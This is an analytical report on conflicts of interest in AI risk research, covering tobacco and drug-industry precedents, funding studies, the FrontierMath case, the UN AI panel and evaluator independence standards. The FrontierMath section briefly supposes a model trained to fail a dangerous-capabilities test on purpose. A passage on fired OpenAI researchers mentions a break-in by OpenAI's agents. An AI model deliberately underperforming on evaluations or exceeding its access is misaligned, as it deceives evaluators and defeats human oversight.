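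Scientists have good reason to be careful with small relative risks, because other differences between exposed and unexposed people can produce them. But a fixed cut-off discards such a finding even when laboratory evidence supports it. Bero writes that the EPA improved its assessment in response to valid criticisms from the industry, although the number of comments probably delayed the assessment. By late 2000 the European Union had not adopted a resolution on the code.

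Reviewers with industry ties also drew different conclusions than other reviewers did from much the same published research. Bero describes an earlier study of 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. The odds of concluding that it was harmless were 88 times as high for reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry as for other reviews. The interval is wide, from 16 to 477, but even 16 is a very large effect. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

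British American Tobacco (BAT) had more success with the rules for making policy. *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) reviewed nearly 6,800 documents, mostly from the company, and drew on interviews with 16 people. In the mid-1990s BAT's managers decided to lobby for a legal requirement that the EU justify new laws through risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. They hoped this would prevent bans on public smoking. On a consultant's advice, BAT worked through other organisations, chiefly a Brussels think tank, and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies.

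In 1997 EU governments added a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam that told the European Commission to keep the burden of its proposals on businesses and others minimal and proportionate to the objective. British American Tobacco (BAT) called this an "important victory". Europe's main employers' federation had already supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995, so the treaty might have changed without BAT. Tobacco companies later used the new procedures to challenge smoking laws, but by 2010 they had only delayed them.

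Cost-benefit analysis is a legitimate tool, but it gives companies an advantage because they hold the figures on what a law will cost them, while the health benefits are spread out, delayed and hard to price. When the EU proposed stricter rules on chemicals, the Commission hired a consultancy that was already working for the German chemical industry. The consultancy used the same methods for both clients, and its cost estimates were 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative ones. Formal analysis can also work against a company's interests, and British American Tobacco's consultant warned that formal risk assessment might simply confirm that second-hand smoke was dangerous.

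A similar dispute about proof is under way in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for more evidence with statements made in defence of tobacco and fossil fuels. One of its examples is an article whose seventeen authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Five of them had company ties that the article did not mention, including Meta's vice-president of AI research.

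The ties do not make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues identified none for most of the authors. The tobacco parallel is also imperfect, because the tobacco industry knew by the mid-1990s that second-hand smoke was harmful, whereas people sincerely disagree about whether advanced AI will be catastrophic. But the choice of standard strongly affects which risks are judged acceptable. If the gain without a disaster is 0.1 and the loss from a disaster is 1, the risk stops being acceptable when the probability of disaster reaches 9.1%. A regulator that waits to act until disaster is more likely than not in effect raises that limit to 50%.

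### Funding people who already agree

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that drug companies could mislead cardiologists without corrupting any of them. Researchers had disagreed honestly about how to test the drugs. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

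Companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle, and the funding helped Morganroth publish prolifically and gain influence. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he worked with industry.

Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers who care only about the truth. It works as follows:

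- Each researcher chooses between two treatments. The better one, which in the heart example means giving no drug, succeeds 50% of the time, and the drug succeeds 45% of the time.
- Researchers' methods differ, so the drug looks better than it is to some of them and worse to others.
- In each round, researchers test whichever treatment they believe is better, usually 50 to 100 times. They share the results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
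- A company pays for extra tests by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than its true rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.
- Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many tests.

The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. The money produced more results from methods that favoured the company, and more newcomers who learned those methods, without directly changing anyone's methods or beliefs. A researcher who would otherwise run 75 tests a round is more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer with 100 extra tests. If all the researchers used equally accurate methods, the company had nobody to select, so its money had no such effect.

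Independent funding could make matters worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supported anyone who ran more than 75 tests a round. A researcher who ran 60 tests independently and 20 with company funding would qualify, while a colleague who ran only the 60 independent tests would not. The community did better when the agency ignored company-funded tests when deciding whom to support.

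A simulation can show that this process is possible, but not how common it is. Real scientists criticise each other's methods more than the simulated ones do, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the heart drugs' harm. AI risk research does meet the main condition for the process, because its methods vary widely and few have been checked against actual disasters. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies have more influence, measured by citations, though companies may simply choose stronger researchers.

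### Which way does the interest point in AI?

An AI developer, like a drug maker, gains if its product looks safe. But people at leading AI companies have also warned that the technology could destroy humanity, and drug makers rarely give warnings this severe about their products.

Such warnings can be good for business. Jones told SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow, that developers acknowledge AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An investor who hears the claim about danger may find the claim about importance more believable. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that companies which adopt safeguards early may gain more influence over later rules. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards also benefits if the law makes its rivals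 do the same.

A developer can gain both from a high estimate of the danger from AI in general, or from its competitors, and from a low estimate of the danger from its own models. If it considers its rivals reckless, it can more easily argue that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic's first risk report fits this pattern in one respect, since METR found that the company had not adequately supported its verdict of very low risk. But a developer may also warn about AI because it believes the warning, which can be true even if it helps the company.

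Other businesses have simpler incentives. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that new AI rules should wait until the marginal risks are understood. The firm invests in AI companies, which would bear the cost of such rules.

Funders with no product to sell have interests too. Bero expects public health groups to emphasise harm, just as industry groups minimise it, and the American Cancer Society supported Bero's own tobacco research. A foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes has little reason to seek out researchers who think the danger is small. It could produce the effect Holman and Bruner describe, in the opposite direction, by funding honest researchers whose methods give high estimates of risk. Those researchers might estimate a loss of 10, while a developer's might estimate a gain of 0.1.

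A charitable funder may also depend on a company. Philip Morris International financed the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* reports that one of the foundation's grantees opposed a ban on smoking in cars. The grantee told New Zealand legislators that studies had not proven that smoke in a car causes disease.

Opposing biases do not necessarily cancel out. Bero observes that companies can usually afford larger and better coordinated campaigns than health groups, and a reader who took the midpoint between the two sides' estimates would favour whichever side had exaggerated more. Putting each side's values for the gain and the loss into the same formula is more useful, because it shows which values change the verdict.

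## How far does AI risk research depend on AI developers?

Nobody has counted how many AI risk researchers have worked for AI developers or taken their money. The closest count covers social media research, where a few companies also hold most of the data.

### Social media papers in leading journals

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched for the papers' 1,210 authors in a public index of research and in companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. An author had a "disclosable tie" if, within the period covered by the journal's rules on competing interests (three to five years), they had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or written a paper with its employees.

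| Tie to one of the four companies | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie is visible somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records show a tie for at least one author | 49% |
| Public records or CVs show a tie for an author or the editor | 66% |
| An author, the editor or a reviewer has a tie (estimate) | 80% |

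Fewer than half of the papers with ties mentioned them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with a tie.

The 80% estimate depends on how many reviewers have ties, and reviewers are usually anonymous. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could check only 82 who had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had ties. If that rate is typical and each paper has two reviewers, about half of the 101 papers with no known author or editor tie would have at least one reviewer with a tie. That would bring the total share of papers with ties to about 83%. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with an interval from 74% to 85%. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

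Many of these ties are weak. The most common kind was co-writing a paper with a company's employee, which need not involve any money, and one such co-author is enough for a paper to count. But the public data also miss many ties. When the researchers checked the data against editors' CVs, they found only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts seldom appear in such data.

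Most authors had no ties. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Prominent researchers were the most likely to have ties, and those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. Some of them also decide what gets published. About a third of the academic editors had ties, and 11% of the papers these editors handled were by their own recent co-authors. The researchers found no case of an editor without ties handling a recent co-author's paper.

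Ties were about as common as expected in three of the papers' five topics, including mental health. They were more common than expected in work on why people share misinformation, and rarer in work on how platforms behave. This could be because companies steer attention from their products to their users, or because they support people who already preferred to study users. The researchers did not test whether authors with ties reached milder conclusions than others on the same topic.

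Like social media researchers, AI researchers need companies' permission to see usage records or study unreleased systems, and Meta, Google and Microsoft are important in both fields. But the social media figures may not hold for AI. Anyone can test a released AI model by paying for access or downloading an open one, whereas an experiment on Facebook's feed needs Facebook's cooperation. AI researchers also publish mostly at conferences and on company websites, and many openly work for a developer. The share of papers with company ties could therefore be higher in AI, and the share of those ties that are hidden could be lower.

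### Company authors in AI research

Visible ties to companies are common in research on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) used a program to sort the affiliations printed on 58,687 papers and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Most of the papers with a company author were joint work with universities or other non-profit bodies, and only about one in ten had authors solely from industry.

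Printed affiliations don't include grants, free computing power or past jobs, so this method would miss many of the ties that Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted. Most of the papers also have little to do with risk. Company-backed AI research may also be growing more insular. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that industry-funded papers mostly cite other industry-funded papers and cite work without such funding less. This could mean that outside criticism goes unread, but companies may also just be working on different problems.

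*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

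The companies concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, or training models to behave as their makers intend. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for mentions of eight areas where AI products already cause problems in use. The table divides each paper with authors from several institutions among those institutions.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
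|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False or inaccurate output | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

These areas account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by companies, but on these figures universities did only slightly better. Companies had the larger share only on inaccurate output, which accounts for about 1.6% of their papers and 0.8% of university papers. Without it, the shares are roughly 3% and 5%. Customers complain about wrong answers, so a company gains much more by fixing them than by publishing evidence that its chatbot manipulates people.

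The choice of areas also reflects what the researchers consider important. None of the eight areas covers biological weapons, and they blame the companies' emphasis partly on a preoccupation with existential risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the main danger could conclude from the same numbers that the companies have their priorities right. Three foundations paid for the study, and the researchers used OpenAI models to classify the papers.

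The shortage of research on AI in use is a problem for acceptable-risk analysis whatever its cause, because tests before release cannot show how many people a model will harm. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports that public reporting on some harms, including bias and environmental damage, has declined. One interviewee said of bias that "it's not a priority right now".

### OpenAI's economists

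Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a December WIRED report recounted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on harms such as lost jobs and preferred positive findings, including one that its AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

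According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs and was known for political crisis management. A year earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had complained that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me".

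OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work and the team also studied where disruption might arise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should help solve the problems it finds, but an employee could also take it as a warning to consider the company's position before publishing.

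OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, published in April 2026, sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganise them, expand them or change them little. So OpenAI does publish on job losses, but it released this work under "Global Affairs", Lehane's department at the time of the dispute, and the summary stresses that early evidence shows no simple pattern of displacement. That may well be correct, but one publication can't settle whether OpenAI held others back. To check that, an outsider would need a list of every study the team had begun, like the one the FDA has for drug trials.

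Cunningham now works on AI capabilities and evaluation at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. Other economists are forming closer ties with OpenAI, which brings academics onto its team part-time to lead their own projects. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year in several fields, including AI's effect on jobs and the economy, according to its *Head of Econ Lab*. As with any grant, the hope of getting some of that money could influence an economist's work.

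Researchers employed by an AI developer can lose their jobs, a much greater loss than a grant. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Neither side has published enough to show who is right. The fired researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

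### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems used to test AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding the following month, around the time OpenAI presented its new model o3 and the model's FrontierMath score.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was withholding so that it could test models independently. Epoch was still finalising those 50 after o3 was announced. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems, and it had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems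 did not know who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding. Epoch says in a statement that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. The headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes one critic. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

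A mathematics test doesn't estimate risk, and a company wants its model to score high on it. On a test for dangerous abilities, a company may prefer a low score, because it can then release the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer owned the questions and answers of a bioweapons test, it could train a model to fail those questions. An evaluator who didn't know that the developer owned them would have no reason to suspect such training. The FrontierMath case shows that a respected nonprofit once agreed to terms under which it couldn't name its sponsor, though it is not evidence that any company has trained a model to fail a test.

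### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of forty experts, to assess the evidence for governments. The panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report didn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of the members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were "not evidence of capture".

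They also complained that the panel's statements about what AI can do relied heavily on results from developers and groups close to them, even though the panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. An assessor may have to use companies' figures if nobody else has run the tests, but it can say which of its conclusions depend on them.

The panel's donors came under scrutiny in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to people who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline. How serious such a tie is depends partly on how much of a member's income or research budget comes from the donor and how much of the donor's wealth is in AI companies.

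The panel's critics also have ties. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The Omidyar Network has given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, and helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues. So few funders support this work that one funder can support an assessment, its critics and the research on industry influence. Omidyar's grants don't make any of them wrong, and in this case they did not stop one grantee from publishing criticism of another.

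### Philanthropic money

Many groups that study AI risk depend mainly on donations. Epoch AI's detailed donor list, *Funders*, gives amounts for donations totaling about $50 million since 2022. About $47.8 million of that, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $1.2 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested.

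Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It also lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell how much of its income comes from developers. It says that it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it will then have more to spend if AI becomes important.

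Moskovitz and Tallinn have given large sums because they fear that AI could be catastrophic, and they are likely to favour researchers who take the danger seriously. They are also investors who gain if AI companies do well, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A finding that AI is progressing fast would fit both interests, since it makes the companies look more valuable and the danger more urgent, though the finding may also be true. A group with one dominant donor would struggle to survive if it lost that donor's confidence, even if no developer had ever funded it.

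Epoch is a single case, and it mostly measures AI's progress and leaves others to judge the risk. It also discloses enough information for outsiders to make these calculations.

### Have the ties softened any conclusions?

There is a reasonable argument that financial interest has not decided what people say about AI. METR depended on Anthropic for access and still criticised its first risk report, and Anthropic later raised one of its own risk ratings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work, while OpenAI has been accused of playing down the same danger. If financial interest decided what they said, two companies selling similar products should sound more alike.

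These examples show that people with ties to AI developers can reach unwelcome conclusions, but not how often they do. Such a list can't include findings that a company never published. It is also unclear whether the warnings go against a company's interest. According to eWeek, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, though he represented an administration that wanted fewer rules.

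*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviews with 17 of them. Several interviewees doubted the rigour or neutrality of research by companies. One, a manager at a nonprofit, said that companies had "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust, and that people trusted the companies because they employ the best scientists. These interviews recorded impressions of bias but did not measure it, and most of those surveyed were academics, who compete with company laboratories for influence.

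No published study appears to have tested whether funding predicts conclusions about AI risk. The closest research examines other outcomes. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), for example, compares the funding of scientific papers with how their authors used AI. Publicly funded papers were about five percentage points more likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The source of funding accounted for less than one percentage point of the variation between papers.

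The lack of a test is partly due to how few judgements have been published on whether an AI system's risk is acceptable. Suppose 50% of independent analyses and 64% of company-funded ones found a risk acceptable, the same gap as for favourable efficacy results in the Cochrane review of drug trials. By a standard calculation, researchers would need almost 200 analyses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, far more than have been published. They would need only about 30 in each group for a gap as wide as the one Friedman and Friedman found for health hazards, 44% against 12%.

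A study of that size may soon be possible, especially if it covers narrower questions, such as whether a given model helps people make biological weapons. Raters who did not know who funded each paper could score its conclusion and, separately, whether its data supported that conclusion. The study would need to compare papers on the same model or kind of harm, as Oostrom did with pairs of drugs, because developers and universities study different things. Another design, which Bosten and Kleinberg suggest, is to compare researchers' work before and after they join a company. Their data set is public, but it would first need information on who funded the research.

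## Does disclosing conflicts of interest make an analysis more trustworthy?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Disclosure takes little effort, and it lets companies keep funding research and experts keep doing it. In theory, readers then discount the work by the right amount, and some researchers avoid ties they would be embarrassed to admit. Psychologists have tested both effects and found better evidence for the second.

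### A jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers examined it closely and suggested a figure. Guessers and some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, but other advisers earned more if it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser gained from a high guess, the researchers told the guesser so. The table gives averages to the nearest dollar.

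| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. The guessers became more suspicious and took about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but this did not make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues found that disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off. They suggest that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected guessers to discount the advice, and partly because they felt exaggeration was more acceptable once the guessers had been warned.

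These advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they did not have to give reasons. An organisation that publishes risk assessments under its own name has more to lose by exaggerating. But its readers have the same problem as the guessers, who knew the direction of the advisers' bias but not its size.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. It is therefore probably stronger for an official meeting with a company's scientist than for someone reading a report alone.

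### Doctors and peer reviewers

Readers of research may react to disclosure differently from people who receive personal advice. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) surveyed American internists about abstracts of invented drug trials. The abstracts varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder. Of the doctors asked, 269 responded, just over half.

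The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also marked down trials with company funding. The odds that they would rate a trial as rigorous were 37% lower when the abstract disclosed company funding than when it named no funder, and the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. The gap between company and NIH funding was wider, with an odds ratio of 0.52 for willingness to prescribe. At that ratio, if half of doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after reading about an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would be willing after reading about an identical trial funded by a company.

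The doctors applied this discount to the most rigorous trials as well as the weakest. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. Some discount was reasonable, but the doctors' doubts were partly misplaced. Sponsorship bias comes less from poor methods than from missing trials and overly favorable conclusions, which a doctor cannot detect from a single abstract.

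Disclosure barely affected peer reviewers' ratings in a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which of 838 reviewers would see the authors' conflict of interest forms. Both groups rated the manuscripts' overall quality at about 2.7 out of 5 on average. The reviewers may have been right to judge the papers on their merits, or they may have found the forms hard to use. A form also attracts less attention than a funder's name in a short abstract.

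The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. An AI researcher could likewise sell shares or refuse a consulting fee. But disclosure will do less about conflicts that come with the work, such as an employee's salary from the developer or an outside evaluator's reliance on access to its models.

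### What medicine requires

Many medical journals use the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Each author lists all support for the work itself, with no time limit, and other relevant relationships from the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees, payments for talks, patents, board seats and shares. They also list free materials, equipment and writing help. Authors also have to explain the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the article and deciding to publish it.

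A disclosure form depends on authors' honesty and memory, and authors often leave out conflicts, as they do in social media research. For doctors, the United States has a second source. A 2010 law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals to the federal government, which publishes them in a searchable register called Open Payments. The register includes meals, travel, consulting fees, research money and shares held by doctors or their immediate families. Companies that fail to report can be fined.

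Companies must report their payments to doctors in a public register, so anyone can compare a doctor's disclosure with the company's report. But the register has gaps. For example, it does not cover scientists who are not medical professionals, and a company's gift to a charity that then funds a researcher may never appear under the researcher's name. AI companies have no similar duty to report what they pay researchers, so the public mostly depends on researchers to disclose it.

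### The evaluators' own standard

The nearest AI equivalent to the journals' rules is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published the standard on December 4, 2025. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help people cause biological harm, helped write the standard and has adopted it. The evaluators therefore wrote rules for themselves, which is common in a new field but gives outsiders a reason to check the rules for gaps.

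Three of the standard's requirements deal with conflicts:

- **Control (2.2).** The company whose system is under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist has questions about particular ties, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

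The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further, stating that evaluators working inside AI companies should not have other significant business with those companies or accept any reward that depends on the findings.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of social media papers, thinks these rules are far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has financed much work on AI risk.

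People involved in the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's response, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), came on December 3 and opens with an invented case. A man founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. A charity belonging to his father, an investor in the company, funds the organisation. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also fears losing future access if his report is critical. According to Bak-Coleman, no "specific prompt" in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

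The table sets each criticism against the standard and against rules elsewhere. The PNAS and heart association rules are Bak-Coleman's examples.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Rule or proposal elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting | Checklist covers only simultaneous work | PNAS, a scientific journal: disclose interests from the past 48 months |
| Pending job offer | No specific question | US federal officials may not work on matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job |
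| Relatives | Covers direct shares of a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant | The same federal law counts a spouse's and minor children's interests |
| Competitor's stake | Evaluator must disclose it, but 2.2 does not bar control by a competitor | Two American heart associations: panel members with ties to a competing product's maker may not vote on affected recommendations |
| Donor's stake in AI companies | No disclosure duty, according to Bak-Coleman | Transluce: publish the share of revenue from developers and their staff |
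| Hope of future access | No remedy, according to Bak-Coleman | AI Evaluator Forum letter: protect evaluators and their funding from retaliation |

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but the general duty in 2.4 is broader. On a natural reading, an evaluator with a job offer from the company has a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation and must disclose it. Still, a less careful evaluator could answer "No" to every specific question and believe that was enough. Adding a question about the past three or four years and one about job talks would fix much of this problem with little effort.

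The US law in the table has a similar gap over relatives, since it would not automatically count an adult sister's shares. An evaluator whose sister co-founded the company should disclose that, but it is hard to write a rule that covers every sibling, friend and former housemate without collecting a lot of private information.

Recent employment is a more practical problem, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned it at the companies that make them. Bak-Coleman's examples include Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. METR credited Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers risks from AI agents used inside four companies, including OpenAI. According to the report, the exercise began in February 2026, about five months after Cunningham left. Bak-Coleman says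 the report's AEF-1 checklist omits Cunningham's former job at OpenAI.

A journal with a 48-month rule would have required Cunningham to disclose his past employment at OpenAI. But readers might not have known which direction to correct in, as the guessers in the coin experiment did. A former employee may still have friends at the company or shares in it, or may resent it, and Cunningham had criticised OpenAI when he left.

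An outside assessor may have financial ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, though Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing published shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic might like to see its rival criticised, so a favourable assessment from Goodfire would be more convincing than a harsh one.

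Disclosing an evaluator's hope of being invited back doesn't help readers tell a trustworthy evaluator from a compromised one, because every evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has that hope. Protecting evaluators' funding if they reach unflattering conclusions, as the forum's letter proposes, is a better remedy.

### Transluce and METR

Transluce publishes more about its income than AEF-1 appears to require. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and those from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations.

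It may accept payment for evaluations in future, but would have to disclose it. It does not let funders control its output. It holds no shares in AI developers, a condition that Anthropic also sets for its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Nobody may evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, whether directly or through a spouse or dependant.

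The 38% shows how much the organisation might lose. Transluce could probably survive without the 6% from OpenAI employees, but losing the 32% from Anthropic employees would be serious. Staff can be aware of this without any instruction from the donors. Transluce has also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, so nearly a third of the evaluator's income that year came from employees of a direct competitor. Transluce's policy deals with this better than the AEF-1 control rule because it commits Transluce to disclosing, alongside the results, funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

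However, Transluce counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if they worked for the company when they gave the money. This excludes outside investors and former employees who still own a lot of stock, so more than 38% of its revenue could depend on the success of AI companies.

METR has a stricter rule on donations. It takes no money from frontier AI companies and cannot accept gifts made or directed by their employees, though it does get significant free use of their models. The rule does not exclude investors, and METR's list of supporters includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn largely finances. Readers of the list need to know about Tallinn's investment to see the possible conflict.

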